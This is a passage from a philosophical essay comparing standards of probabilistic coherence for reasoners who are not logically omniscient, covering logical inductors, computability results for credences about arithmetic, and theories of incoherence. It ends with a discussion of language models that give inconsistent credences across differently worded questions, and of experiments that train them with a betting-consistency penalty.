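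A logical inductor learns the relations between claims in the same way. If an agent kept giving 0.114 to each of the ten possibilities for each new digit, its probabilities would total 1.14 and it would lose 0.14 each time. A logical inductor must therefore eventually bring the total close to 1, long before it can compute the digits.

It also comes to trust its own future prices. Roughly, its price for a sentence today comes to match the price it expects to give later, because a trader could otherwise profit from the difference. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists this trust among the main properties that make the criterion suitable for reasoners who do not know all of logic.

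### Digits that no efficient trader can predict

Provable patterns are the easy case, but for some digits of pi, an agent may be able to learn only how often a claim of a certain kind is true. Let φₙ be the sentence "the digit of pi in position A(*n*) is 7", where A(*n*) is the Ackermann function with both inputs equal to *n*. On its usual definition, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is too long to write out. The sentences stay short because they give the position by a formula. If the positions were 1, 2, 3 and so on, an efficient trader would have time to compute the digits.

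A series of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency 0.1 if, in every infinite selection that an efficient method could make from it, even with the help of the market's prices, 10% of the sentences are true in the long run. Whether these digits of pi have this property is an assumption. If they do, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 0.10, for roughly the following reasons:

1. Suppose that on infinitely many days *n*, the price of φₙ is 0.08 or less. A trader that buys tickets only on those days is making a selection of the permitted kind, so 10% of its tickets pay in the long run. A thousand tickets cost at most 80, and about 100 of them pay.
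2. Suppose instead that the price is 0.12 or more on infinitely many days. A trader that sells on those days collects at least 120 for a thousand tickets and owes about 100.
3. In both cases the trader can limit its risk by keeping its bets small compared with its funds and by waiting for earlier digits before it bets much more.
4. Neither kind of profit can continue for ever, so the price must eventually stay between 0.08 and 0.12. The same argument works for any narrower range around 0.10.

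The credence in each particular sentence still moves to 0 or 1 once the deductive process settles the digit. Until then, the criterion favours a credence of about 0.10, and the person who always gives 7 a credence of 0.99 eventually violates it.

A logical inductor is guaranteed to be well calibrated, so that about 70% of the claims it gives a probability of 70% are true, only if the frequency of true claims converges. Suppose the first claim is that a certain unpredictable digit is even, the next 10 claims are all that a second such digit is even, the next 100 are all that a third is even, and so on. A credence of 0.5 is right for each claim. But after a block of a billion true claims, at least 90% of all the claims the agent has assigned 0.5 are true, and if the next block is false, most of them are false by the end of that block. Poor calibration on a given day therefore does not always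 mean that the agent has reasoned badly.

### What the criterion allows on any given day

The standard is weak because the credences someone holds on a single day can never violate it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if we change a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, for instance by setting every price to 0 on day 23, the result is still a logical inductor. A person who lives to 80 has about 29,000 days, and any credences they hold on those days could be the start of a series that meets the criterion.

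Even without such sabotage, the prices can be very strange. On day 17, a logical inductor that has not yet learned how "and" works for sentences A and B might give 0.01 to B and 0.12 to "A and B". The usual formula for the probability of A given B would then produce 1,200%. The program that Garrabrant and colleagues construct is incoherent every day, because it gives a price above 0 to only finitely many sentences, which always leaves some sentences priced at 0 along with their negations.

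The theory also doesn't specify how many days an agent needs to learn a particular pattern. The guarantee about φₙ on day *n* holds "eventually", which could mean after more days than the universe will last. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and grant that it wastes resources. It also doesn't select which problems to work on, so it doesn't answer Savage's question about the effort of computing a digit.

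There is still a good argument for the criterion as a standard for methods of reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues required only that their program be computable and that no efficient trader exploit it. These two requirements imply ten other properties that philosophers and mathematicians had proposed for good reasoning about logic, including coherence in the limit and a form of calibration. The probability axioms similarly follow from the requirement to avoid Dutch books. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests using such a method in a program that interacts with another program whose code it can read, and that needs some degree of confidence about what the other will do before it can prove anything.

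But a standard for methods can't replace a standard for credences. The agent with 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails has made a mistake it could correct at once, and the fact that it would stop making such mistakes after some unknown number of days doesn't excuse this one. The long-run view is best at explaining what is wrong with an agent that never learns. To criticize what an agent believes today, we also need something like Hacking's standard.

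### No program can be coherent about all of arithmetic

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that no program can have credences that cover all of arithmetic and are coherent from the first day. They begin with two conditions that the philosopher Hilary Putnam set for a formal theory of inductive reasoning. Its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, so it must at least include arithmetic. Its probabilities should also be accessible to us, which ideally means that a program can compute them to any desired precision.

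They first examine a framework that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982. It requires certainty about every truth of arithmetic and assumes a fixed domain, so in every possible case the numbers are exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on. The arithmetical sentences with credence 1 would be exactly the true ones, so a formula of arithmetic that defined the credences would also define truth in arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved no formula can do. Since a formula can define whatever a program can compute, no program can compute these credences either.

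The fixed domain also implies the Gaifman condition. This requires the credence in "some number has property F" to be the limit, as *n* grows, of the credences in "one of the first *n* numbers has property F". Mercier and colleagues show that the condition causes the same trouble by itself, even if the agent has to be certain only of what Peano arithmetic proves. Goldbach's conjecture about even numbers as sums of two primes shows why:

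1. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample. Peano arithmetic can prove this by checking that number, so a coherent agent gives the conjecture a credence of 0.
2. If the conjecture is true, Peano arithmetic can prove it for each even number by finding the two primes. The agent's credence that there is a counterexample among the first *n* numbers is then 0, for every *n*.
3. By the Gaifman condition, its credence that there is any counterexample is also 0, so it gives the conjecture a credence of 1.

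The agent is certain of the correct answer either way. Repeating the argument for more complicated sentences gives every truth of arithmetic a credence of 1 and every falsehood 0, which leads back to Tarski's theorem.

If we drop both the fixed domain and the Gaifman condition, the agent only has to be certain of theorems and, when the axioms prove two claims incompatible, have a credence in their disjunction equal to the sum of its credences in each. A program can then approach coherent credences in the limit. It goes through all sentences in order and accepts each one unless its negation follows from the axioms and the sentences already accepted, in which case it accepts the negation. It can't always tell whether the negation follows, but it can assume that it doesn't, and go back and revise if it finds a proof. Its verdict on each sentence eventually stops changing. Accepted sentences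 get a credence of 1 and the others 0, and a weighted average of several such assignments gives credences in between.

Even these weaker requirements rule out a program that computes its coherent credences outright. The proof turns such a program into something that Gödel showed to be impossible:

1. Suppose a program could compute coherent credences for all sentences of arithmetic to any desired precision.
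2. We could then go through the sentences and choose either each sentence or its negation, so that everything chosen so far has a joint credence above 0. At least one of the two always qualifies, because their joint credences with the earlier choices add up to the credence in the earlier choices. The program can find one that does by computing both more and more precisely until one is clearly above 0.
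3. The chosen sentences would be consistent with the axioms and would answer every question in arithmetic, and a program could list them.
4. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no program can list such a set.

The table sets out which assumptions lead to which result.

| What the agent must be certain of | Gaifman condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every truth of arithmetic | Yes, because of the fixed domain | No formula of arithmetic defines the credences |
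| Every theorem of Peano arithmetic | Yes, as a separate assumption | The same, because the agent again knows every truth |
| Every theorem of Peano arithmetic | No | A program can approach the credences in the limit but never compute them |

Mercier and colleagues do not think it is enough for an agent's probabilities to approach coherent ones in the limit, because we can never tell how close the current figure is, or even whether it is too high or too low. They think Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead dismisses long-run guarantees too quickly, since statisticians sensibly rely on results about ever larger samples. But statisticians have some idea of how fast their estimates improve, and there is no guarantee here about the speed of improvement.

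This criticism also applies to the limiting prices of a logical inductor, which are computable only in the limit. It applies less strongly to the daily prices, which a program does compute and which can reflect a pattern before the proofs arrive, though again nobody can say how soon. Logical inductors also don't satisfy the Gaifman condition. For any particular search for a contradiction in the axioms of Peano arithmetic, however long, a logical inductor for that theory comes to put a price near 1 on the claim that the search will fail. But if the axioms are consistent, its price for the general claim that they are consistent settles strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms can't prove that claim.

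How much this matters for coherence at a finite time depends on how many sentences the agent has credences in. For any finite list there are coherent credences, and a program could store them, so the theorem doesn't excuse an agent who gives 0.7 to heads and 0.6 to tails. But no general method can supply coherent credences for whatever sentences of arithmetic may come up. Unlike checking a large but finite set of credences for coherence in propositional logic, which may take too long, this can't be done in any amount of time. Smithies could still call full coherence an ideal, but no computer, however fast, could be his ideal agent.

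Mercier and colleagues would like a computable theory that is less demanding but still constrained by logic. One option they mention is to spread credences over impossible worlds and require only that an agent that has learned both A and that A implies B be certain of B. They leave open whether this would work.

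## Where the standards disagree about the same cases

Five cases from earlier sections show most of the disagreement between the standards. One agent gives a credence of 0.1 to each possible value of the googolth digit of pi. Pierre has a credence of 0.7 that Londres is pretty and 0.6 that London is not. A third agent has a credence of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in not-heads. A fourth gives a credence of 0.5 to each of three claims and 0 to every conjunction of two of them. The fifth is the chess player who knew the rules but made a move that allowed a forced checkmate. In the table, "at fault" means that the agent falls short of the standard, whether or not anyone should blame it.

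| Case | Full coherence | Coherence with what the agent has ruled out | Divided minds | Degrees of coherence | Coherence in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in each digit of pi | At fault: mathematics settles the digit | Not at fault: all ten digits are still open | Not at fault: the answer is not obvious | Undecided: 0.9 or 0, depending on which worlds count | Not at fault |
| Pierre | Not at fault: thought alone can't identify the cities | Not at fault: there may be two cities | Not at fault: he can coherently suppose there are two cities | Undecided: 0.15 or 0, depending on what his beliefs are about | Not at fault |
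| 0.7 and 0.6 | At fault | At fault: the agent sees that only one can be true | Undecided: at fault if both credences guide one choice | At fault, by 0.15 | Not at fault today |
| The three claims | At fault | At fault if the agent understands "and" | Undecided: at fault if it has all three claims in mind | At fault, by 1/12 | Not at fault today |
| The missed checkmate | At fault: it follows from the rules and the position | Undecided: was more thought worth the time? | Undecided: the theory says little about combining many facts | Undecided: it depends on which worlds count | Not at fault in one game |

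The column for full coherence extends Smithies's view to arithmetic and uses Chalmers's way of choosing the possible cases, under which Pierre is not at fault. The last column lists no faults because Garrabrant and colleagues' criterion applies to methods, and nobody can violate it on a single day.

The entry on divided minds for the three claims follows from Elga and Rayo's rule that an agent must treat "and" correctly for the sentences it is attending to. An agent thinking only about A and B can give some weight to worlds where people use "A and C" in an unusual way, so it can coherently have all six credences. Once it thinks about A, B and C together, it can no longer coherently have all six.

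### Whether the agent must be able to find the incoherence

The standards disagree about pi and the checkmate mainly because they disagree about how much the agent's own abilities matter. Those abilities matter a good deal on Worsnip's general account of incoherence. In *What is (in)coherence?*, he proposes that attitudes are incoherent if anyone who has them is disposed to give up at least one on becoming fully aware of having them all, and if this disposition is part of what it is to have those attitudes.

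An agent that notices it has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in not-heads will probably find it hard to keep both. But the mathematician who gave Fermat's last theorem a credence of 0.9 in 1980 could be fully aware of trusting the axioms and doubting the theorem without feeling pressure to change either attitude. Worsnip leaves open whether probabilistic coherence is a genuine requirement. His account seems to imply that full probabilistic coherence is not one, because he counts a requirement as genuine only if everything it forbids is incoherent in his sense.

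Fullhart and Martinez (2023), in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, object that Worsnip has the explanation backwards. When people notice that they believe both X and not-X, they realise that the two can't both be true, and then reason about which to give up. The conflict therefore explains their disposition to drop one of the beliefs. Fullhart and Martinez propose that a set of attitudes is coherent if there is a logically possible world where the agent has those attitudes and they are all satisfied, meaning that its beliefs are true, it carries out its intentions and it gets what it desires. This definition doesn't depend on whether the agent could notice a conflict.

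On this account, an agent can coherently believe X and "if X then Y" without believing Y, because there are worlds where X and Y are true and the agent has no belief about Y. But suppose the agent also cares whether Y is true, meaning that it wants to believe Y if and only if Y is true. In any world where its beliefs are true and it gets what it wants, it believes Y, so its attitudes there differ from its actual ones. Its actual attitudes are therefore incoherent.

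The condition about caring works well for the chess player, who wants to know whether the move is safe, but badly for mathematicians. Suppose two people in 1980 believe the usual axioms and have no belief about Fermat's theorem. The first has spent years trying to find out whether it is true, and the second has no interest in it. On Fullhart and Martinez's account, only the first is incoherent. Dogramaci's norms also take account of the agent's interests, but they add the condition that the agent must be in a position to know the answer. Without some such condition, people can become incoherent just by taking an interest in a hard problem.

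Pettigrew's standard does not guarantee that agents can find their incoherence either. An agent that has ruled out every world where "and", "or" and "not" work unusually can find the conflict among the three claims in a minute, but with a hundred claims it may face a satisfiability problem it could never solve. A standard that counts only discoverable incoherence must therefore limit how much work the agent has to do to combine what it already knows.

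Defenders of an unlimited standard that excuses Pierre have to explain why the proof of Fermat's theorem counts as available to the mathematician, while the fact that London is Londres doesn't count as available to Pierre. Pierre could learn that fact by asking a bilingual neighbour, whereas the proof took centuries to find. If defenders can't explain the difference, they should accept some limit based on what agents can do.

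How people judge their earlier credences is also relevant. An agent that notices that its credences of 0.7 and 0.6 add up to more than 1 will probably regard them as a mistake. Mathematicians seem more likely to say that a proof taught them something than that their earlier doubts were a mistake. If they did regard those doubts as a mistake, this would count in favour of the unlimited standard.

### Beliefs that never guide the same choice

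Stalnaker held that all of a person's actions may be rational if a coherent picture of the world guides each of them, even if no single picture guides them all. Worsnip instead uses divided minds to explain how people manage to be incoherent. In his example, you intend to tell a friend that her partner is cheating on her, and you know the only way is to phone her today. The call would be awkward, so you avoid thinking about your intention and the need to phone at the same time, and you never form the intention to phone. Worsnip counts your attitudes as incoherent even though you keep them apart, because you would give one up if you considered them together.

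Both of those attitudes bear on whether to phone, so it is easy to see why they should fit together. It is harder to see why the attitudes should fit together in another of Worsnip's examples. A philosopher prefers writing to volunteering at a homeless shelter, volunteering to watching an old television series, and watching the series to writing. Each preference seems sensible to him while he considers only those two options. He always has a favourite when he must choose between two, but if he must choose among all three, he will prefer one of the others to whichever he picks.

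Separate choices can also have consequences that add up. Suppose a bookmaker sells an agent a ticket on heads for 0.70 on Monday and a ticket on not-heads for 0.60 on Tuesday, and the agent has forgotten Monday's purchase by then. We could describe this agent as having two fragments:

| Condition | Credence in heads | Credence in not-heads |
|---|---|---|
| Considering a ticket on heads | 0.7 | 0.3 |
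| Considering a ticket on not-heads | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Each row is coherent, and the agent's choice on each day is reasonable given the credences in that day's row. But the same agent pays for both tickets, so it loses 0.30 overall.

The example also raises the worry that we could excuse any incoherence by adding rows. Elga and Rayo want the conditions to be fine enough to capture as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it in a reasonably systematic way. This requirement rules out a separate row for every odd remark. It may not rule out the table above, because overrating whatever is on offer is a systematic habit. Elga and Rayo could still criticise the agent for not stopping to think, since on their theory it is often rational to think in ways that unify one's mind.

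A divided mind also has advantages. Elga and Rayo cite Cherniak's argument that creatures like us must constantly find relevant memories quickly, and so need a small store that they can search fast but not exhaustively. They also cite Andy Egan's suggestion that creatures whose senses immediately produce beliefs, some of them false, may need fragmented beliefs. Presumably this is because a mistake does less damage if it affects only some of what the creature does.

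So it matters whether the separate choices affect the same outcome. If they do, as with the two tickets, keeping the credences apart does not remove the fault, and defenders of division should admit this. If they never do, and unifying the beliefs would take more effort than it saved, anyone who demands unity should explain what the agent would gain. Lewis's three beliefs about the streets and railway in Princeton may have been harmless while he kept to familiar routes, but they would have caused trouble if he had tried to draw a map.

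### Kolodny's challenge

Niko Kolodny questions whether coherence matters in itself. In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?* he describes the supposed demand that our beliefs and intentions be coherent as the "Myth of Formal Coherence". According to Daoust (2020), Kolodny thinks that there is no reason to be consistent and that what matters is acquiring true beliefs.

Kolodny still has to explain why incoherence looks like a fault. According to Rosa's *Coherence and Knowability*, his explanation is that no body of evidence supports both X and not-X, so someone who believes both must have misjudged the evidence for at least one. The incoherence is a sign of that mistake and disappears once the person corrects it. On this account, wanting coherence for its own sake would be a fixation on mental tidiness.

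Suppose someone believes both X and not-X, has excellent evidence for X, and becomes consistent by giving up X. This person is now coherent but still believes not-X, which the evidence contradicts. Anyone who thinks coherence has value in itself must say that the change improved something, and it is hard to see what it improved.

Kolodny's explanation works less well for credences if evidence can be vague. Suppose the evidence about a coin makes any credence from 0.3 to 0.7 reasonable for heads, and the same for not-heads. Then neither a credence of 0.7 in heads nor one of 0.6 in not-heads misjudges the evidence. Yet someone who holds both and bets accordingly can be guaranteed to lose money, and the pair is accuracy-dominated, meaning that some other pair is more accurate however the coin lands. Kolodny could reply that accuracy is what we have reason to pursue and coherence is only a means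 to it, but he would have to admit that the mistake lies in the combination of credences.

Errol Lord denies that evidence ever permits a range of credences, a claim that Fullhart and Martinez call controversial. If he is right, at least one of the two credences doesn't fit the evidence, and Kolodny's explanation covers the case. If he is wrong, Kolodny's followers need a different explanation.

Jonathan Way notes in *Reasons and Rationality* that if we have no reason to be consistent, we might doubt that rationality requires consistency. Worsnip thinks there can be genuine requirements that nobody has a reason to obey. Victorian etiquette had real rules that a historian can get wrong, but that gives us no reason to follow them. Similarly, the table might correctly show who is incoherent even if Kolodny is right that incoherence does not matter in itself.

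### Rosa's answer

Rosa objects that beliefs may all fit the evidence and still be incoherent together. For example, someone might believe X and also believe that their evidence does not support X. Many philosophers think misleading evidence can support both beliefs at once, but holding them together seems incoherent.

He proposes that the problem with incoherent beliefs is that nobody could know them all at once. Nobody can know both X and not-X, because one of them is false. Nobody can know both X and that their evidence does not support X, because knowing X requires evidence that supports it. Knowledge is the best state a belief can be in, so incoherent beliefs can't all be in it. Believing X while believing that one's evidence does not support X is also a test case for Fullhart and Martinez. Their account makes this combination coherent if a belief is satisfied whenever it is true, but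 incoherent if only knowledge satisfies a belief.

Someone who thinks that at least one of their many beliefs is false can't know everything they believe, but may still be reasonable. So Rosa does not claim that a set of beliefs is incoherent whenever nobody could know all of them.

Rosa's account covers credences by treating them as beliefs about probabilities. Nobody can know both that heads is 70% probable and that not-heads is 60% probable. Nor can anyone know both that a claim is 80% probable and that something it entails is only 70% probable. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, Christensen suggested that having more credence in P than in "P or Q" falls short of the ideal in much the same way as believing P and disbelieving "P or Q". Rosa's account would explain the similarity, because in each case the two attitudes can't both be knowledge.

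Lacking a belief can't be knowledge, so Rosa needs another test for it. He says it is acceptable to lack a belief if one is not in a position to know that it is true, and to suspend judgement on a question if one is not in a position to know the answer. By this test, believing X without believing Y is incoherent only if one cannot know X without being in a position to know Y.

In *Coherence and Incoherence*, Risberg and Fogal (2025) criticise accounts, such as Rosa's, that explain incoherence as a guaranteed failure of some kind. They object that these accounts treat attitudes as coherent whenever they are not incoherent. For example, the beliefs that there is a hen in the yard and that Rome is hot would count as coherent because they don't conflict, even though neither supports the other. They prefer an account based on support.

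### Logical facts the agent cannot work out

Hard theorems cause trouble for Rosa's account of missing beliefs. Suppose that Y follows from X, and someone who knows X lacks the skill to derive Y. If being in a position to know Y requires that skill, this person knows X without being in a position to know Y. It would then be coherent for them to believe X without believing Y. Rosa offers two ways to avoid this result for those who think such a person is incoherent:

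- We could say that a person is in a position to know Y if there is a possible future, starting from their actual past, in which they have acquired the skill and know Y. Rosa takes this idea from Chalmers.
- We could keep the ordinary meaning of "in a position to know", but ask only what is possible for thinkers with unlimited powers of reasoning.

Both proposals imply that it was incoherent in 1980 to believe the axioms and suspend judgement about Fermat's Last Theorem, but neither explains why this should trouble a mathematician who did so. In the ordinary sense, the mathematician could have known the axioms without being in a position to know the theorem, so both attitudes could have been at their best. They fail only by the standard of a better reasoner, and Smithies and Pettigrew disagree about whether that standard applies to ordinary people. Rosa regards coherence as an ideal that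 people can only approximate, and so finds the idealization unsurprising. Someone who thinks that coherence depends on the agent's own abilities would not accept this.

The appeal to possible futures also needs a restriction. In one possible future, Pierre learns that London is Londres, but we don't want to conclude that he is already in a position to know it. The appeal must therefore be limited to futures in which the person reasons better but has no new information about the world. This restriction brings back Foley's question of why logic should be singled out.

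Whether the agent with a credence of 0.1 in each digit of pi has knowledge depends on what kind of probability its beliefs are about. It can know that 7 has a probability of 0.1 given what it has worked out so far, and likewise for the other nine digits. If its belief is instead about a probability that gives every mathematical truth a value of 1, the belief is false and can't be knowledge. Rosa does not say which kind he means, so his account is compatible with both Hacking's verdict and Smithies's.

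A referee asked Rosa whether the impossibility of knowledge is a better explanation than incoherence itself. Rosa grants that the point is fair but finds it inconclusive. Kolodny could press it further by arguing that if someone believes both X and not-X, the false belief would fail to be knowledge even if the person gave up the true one. The combination again seems to be only a sign of the problem. A better case for Rosa would be one where holding two beliefs together stops at least one of them from being knowledge when it otherwise would be. His example about evidence might be one. A person may know X on good evidence, then lose that knowledge by coming to believe, wrongly, that the evidence is poor. If this can happen, the combination itself does harm, and Kolodny would have to explain that harm.

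## Why a trained system can be incoherent across separate questions

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Companies turn these programs into assistants that answer questions in many separate conversations. If one person asks whether a claim is true and another asks whether it is false, neither conversation contains both answers. This is a real case similar to the imaginary agent that bought a ticket on heads on Monday and forgot about it by Tuesday.

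### Reading a credence from a model

An elicited credence is the probability we get from a system by asking a particular question and reading the answer in a particular way. One way is to use the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. Suppose a question ends with "Answer yes or no", and the model gives 0.6 to "yes", 0.2 to "no" and 0.2 to everything else. If we ignore everything else, its credence in the claim is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Dragonevskiy reads credences this way, and leaves out questions where the acceptable answers have a total probability below 0.5.

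This method does not suit models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that a probability read at the first token is not the probability of such a model's final answer.

We can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as 95%. The model writes this number as text, so it assigns probabilities to the possible digits. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses those probabilities to get a finer estimate. If the first digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the second digit is always 5, the average is 92%, though any single answer would be 95% or 85%.

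The method used to measure a model's confidence can greatly change the result. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five models on four sets of factual questions. They kept each model's answer fixed, changed only the text before it, and scored the answer by the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. The models had originally answered a prompt that asked for a short guess and a probability. The average score was 0.732 after that prompt and 0.149 after the bare question.

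One likely reason is that a token score also measures how probable the wording is. A model that would normally begin its answer with "The capital of Australia is" gives "Canberra" a low probability as the first word, even if its full answer would almost always name Canberra. Rescaling the scores would not remove the difference, because the order of the answers changed too. The chance that a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one rose from 0.568 after the bare question to 0.757 after the original prompt.

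It is also unclear whether these numbers express beliefs. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive, and add that even if models have them, current methods may not track them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, computed sure losses for 15 models and treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, whether or not the responses express beliefs. That is enough for the betting argument, since someone who trades at a model's stated prices loses the same money either way. But to blame the model for a conflict between its answers, we need to know what the answers are about, as we did with Pierre.

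### What next-token training rewards

In the first and longest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and gives probabilities for the next token. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty.

Suppose a context continues with "true" 70% of the time and "false" 30% of the time. If the model gives "true" a probability of *q*, its average penalty is −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *q* = 0.7. An ideal predictor therefore reproduces the frequencies in the text separately for each context.

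The penalty is computed separately for the answer in each context. Training may still make the answers agree, because the same parameters produce all of them, but agreement does not itself reduce the penalty. If the frequencies in the training data differ between two contexts, agreement increases it.

### Two authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy turns this observation into a theorem about a body of text by two authors who write equally often. Each author is consistent, but one always asserts a certain claim and the other always denies it. The author who asserts the claim writes formally in a share (1 + *ρ*)/2 of documents, where *ρ* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly style is linked to author. The author who denies the claim writes informally in the same share.

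With *ρ* = 0.4 that share is 0.7, and 1,000 documents divide as follows:

| | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts the claim | 350 | 150 |
| Denies the claim | 150 | 350 |

Of the 500 formal documents, 350 assert the claim, so the ideal predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.7 in a formal context. Of the 500 informal documents, 150 assert it, so its probability in an informal context is 0.3. The negation gets 0.3 in formal contexts and 0.7 in informal ones, so the predictor's credences are coherent within each style.

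Now suppose we count the formal and the informal version as the same question. A bettor sells the system a ticket on the claim for 0.70 in a formal conversation and buys one from it for 0.30 in an informal one. The tickets cancel whether or not the claim is true, and the bettor keeps 0.40. In general the profit is *ρ*. (Two tickets have changed hands, so the loss per unit staked, the measure Dragonevskiy uses in his experiments, is 0.2.)

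The predictor could avoid this loss by giving 0.5 in both styles, but its average penalty would then rise from about 0.611 to 0.693. Training therefore pushes it away from the consistent answer. More text and a larger model do not fix the inconsistency, since they only bring the system closer to the ideal predictor. According to Dragonevskiy, only a term that compares answers across contexts can make them consistent.

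Dragonevskiy acknowledges that the mathematics is just Bayes' theorem. The result assumes perfect training on this one penalty, whereas companies usually train assistants further, for example on people's ratings of their answers. It also does not explain how a model can have a credence of 0.7 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation within a single style. He attributes such conflicts to limits on what models can represent.

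### One question or two

One can argue that the ideal predictor has made no mistake. Style is good evidence about who wrote a document, and the author determines what the document asserts, so a predictor that ignored style would discard relevant evidence.

Dragonevskiy accepts this, and bases his reply on how people use the finished system. Users freely choose whether to type a question informally, and their choice carries no information about whether the claim is true. The organisation that runs the system can therefore declare that a question is the same in either style. Once it does, someone can exploit the gap between 0.7 and 0.3, however good the reasons behind each number. He describes the defect as a mismatch between imitating the text, which training rewards, and what users of an assistant need.

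Both sides can be right, because they are discussing different claims. "This document goes on to assert the claim" is more probable for formal documents than for informal ones, so 0.7 and 0.3 are coherent as forecasts of text. Lewis defended Pierre in a similar way, by treating his credences as being about two cities. "The claim is true" should have one probability, whatever the style of the question, so the two numbers conflict when a company presents them as answers about the world.

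Pierre was not at fault, because no amount of reasoning would have revealed his conflict to him. By contrast, a model that can paraphrase and translate could presumably recognise two wordings of one question. But if the wordings arrive in separate conversations, it has no opportunity to compare its answers. In this respect it resembles the divided minds that Elga and Rayo describe. The people who train and run the system can compare the answers, so they seem to bear most of the responsibility.

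Two strangers who get conflicting answers may lose nothing if their decisions are unrelated, but an insurer that used such answers to set thousands of prices could lose a lot of money.

Dragonevskiy's reply depends on the declaration being correct. A chemist and a cook who each ask whether a powder is a salt may mean different things, and a system that always gave them the same answer would be wrong for one of them. Giving different answers to two wordings is a defect only if the wordings mean the same thing, which somebody has to decide.

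### Training against a bettor

If the trouble is that training never compares answers, an obvious remedy is to add a penalty for inconsistent answers. Dragonevskiy tried this in several experiments. His single-author preprint has not been peer reviewed. He wrote down his criteria for success before each run, but kept the files himself instead of filing them with an outside registry. Nobody else seems to have published a test of his training method. Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence independently, but did not train any models.

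He began by measuring four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. He planned to abandon the project if the median sure loss was below 0.05 per unit staked for every model. All four medians were below 0.05, but he continued because losses were larger on some kinds of question. Between a Russian yes-or-no version and an English true-or-false version of the same question, the average loss was 0.151 for the smallest model and 0.064 for the largest. This looks like the gap in the theorem, but he does not count it as a test because he found it only after the planned analysis had failed.

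He also had trouble reading the credences. In one run, a Cyrillic letter that marked an answer option matched the first token of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the answers, so he discarded that run.

In the training experiments, the new penalty equals the sure loss per unit staked on two kinds of bet:

- For a claim and its negation in one format, it is half the distance between the sum of the two credences and 1.
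- For one claim in two formats, it is half the gap between the credences.

Dragonevskiy first trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model four times on factual questions alone, and four times on the same questions with the betting penalty added. On claims he had kept out of training, the median loss on negations was 0.331 without the penalty and 0.003 with it.

But in two of the four runs with the penalty, the model collapsed, doing no better than chance on questions that require chaining two comparisons, such as working out who is oldest from two statements about age. Dragonevskiy found two ways for this to happen. A model could give everything a credence of 0.5, or it could give extreme credences that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth. Both pass the bettor's check, which tests only whether the answers fit together.

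He therefore added a penalty for squared error on claims whose truth he knew, gave the betting penalty less weight, and kept the version from each run that did best on separate questions. The table gives averages over ten runs of each kind of training. He does not report question scores for the runs that used the squared-error penalty without the betting penalty.

| | Before training | Factual questions only | With squared error | With squared error and betting penalty |
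|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median loss on negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Mean loss between formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |
| Correct on factual questions | 55.3% | 83.2% | – | 84.8% |
| Correct on chained questions | 73.0% | 94.0% | – | 91.4% |

Eight of the ten runs with the betting penalty met his standard for stability. The losses between formats are the most informative result because they fell only when the training compared answers. Scoring each answer more strictly on its own did not reduce them. This fits the theorem's account of what ordinary training lacks, but it does not show that disagreeing authors caused the gap, since a comparison penalty might also close a gap with some other cause.

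The effect also appeared in Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family, where the loss between formats fell from 0.125 to 0.061 over six runs. The betting penalty reduced the median loss on negations from 0.126 to 0.0052 when they used a Russian phrase for "it is false that" that never appeared in training. The model had therefore learned more than the specific wording used in training, although its loss on that wording was much smaller still.

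In these experiments Dragonevskiy worked out the best bets himself, which nobody could do for all the claims in ordinary text. So he also trained a small network to choose among four genuine bets and four decoys without telling it which were which. The network learned to put about 75% of its stake on the genuine bets, up from about half. All the claims came from templates, so it is still unknown whether the method works on free text.

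### Coherence through overconfidence

The results were less stable for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The betting penalty removed its losses on negations, but in one of the four runs its score on factual questions fell to 51.3%. Four later runs with other weightings avoided this drop, which is encouraging, but four runs are too few to establish that those weightings reliably prevent it.

Results from the same model cast doubt on the measure itself. Before any of this training, the model's median loss within a single format was only 0.0001, which looks like near-perfect coherence. Dragonevskiy then measured the model's confidence on a scale from 0 (a credence of 0.5) to 1 (complete certainty). Its scores were almost always close to 1. Even the tenth percentile was between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the kind of question, and a score of 0.70 corresponds to a credence of roughly 0.95 or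 0.05.

Many of the questions were about invented people and objects, where no such confidence could be justified. A system that is certain of one answer to every question, and certain that its negation is false, loses nothing to a bettor within one format, even if it has little evidence. At least part of the model's apparent coherence was therefore overconfidence. Its confidence also did not carry over between wordings. For questions about the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers, the median loss was between 0.43 and 0.48 when Dragonevskiy included bets across formats. The maximum loss for two such bets is 0.5, so the model was often nearly certain of incompatible answers.

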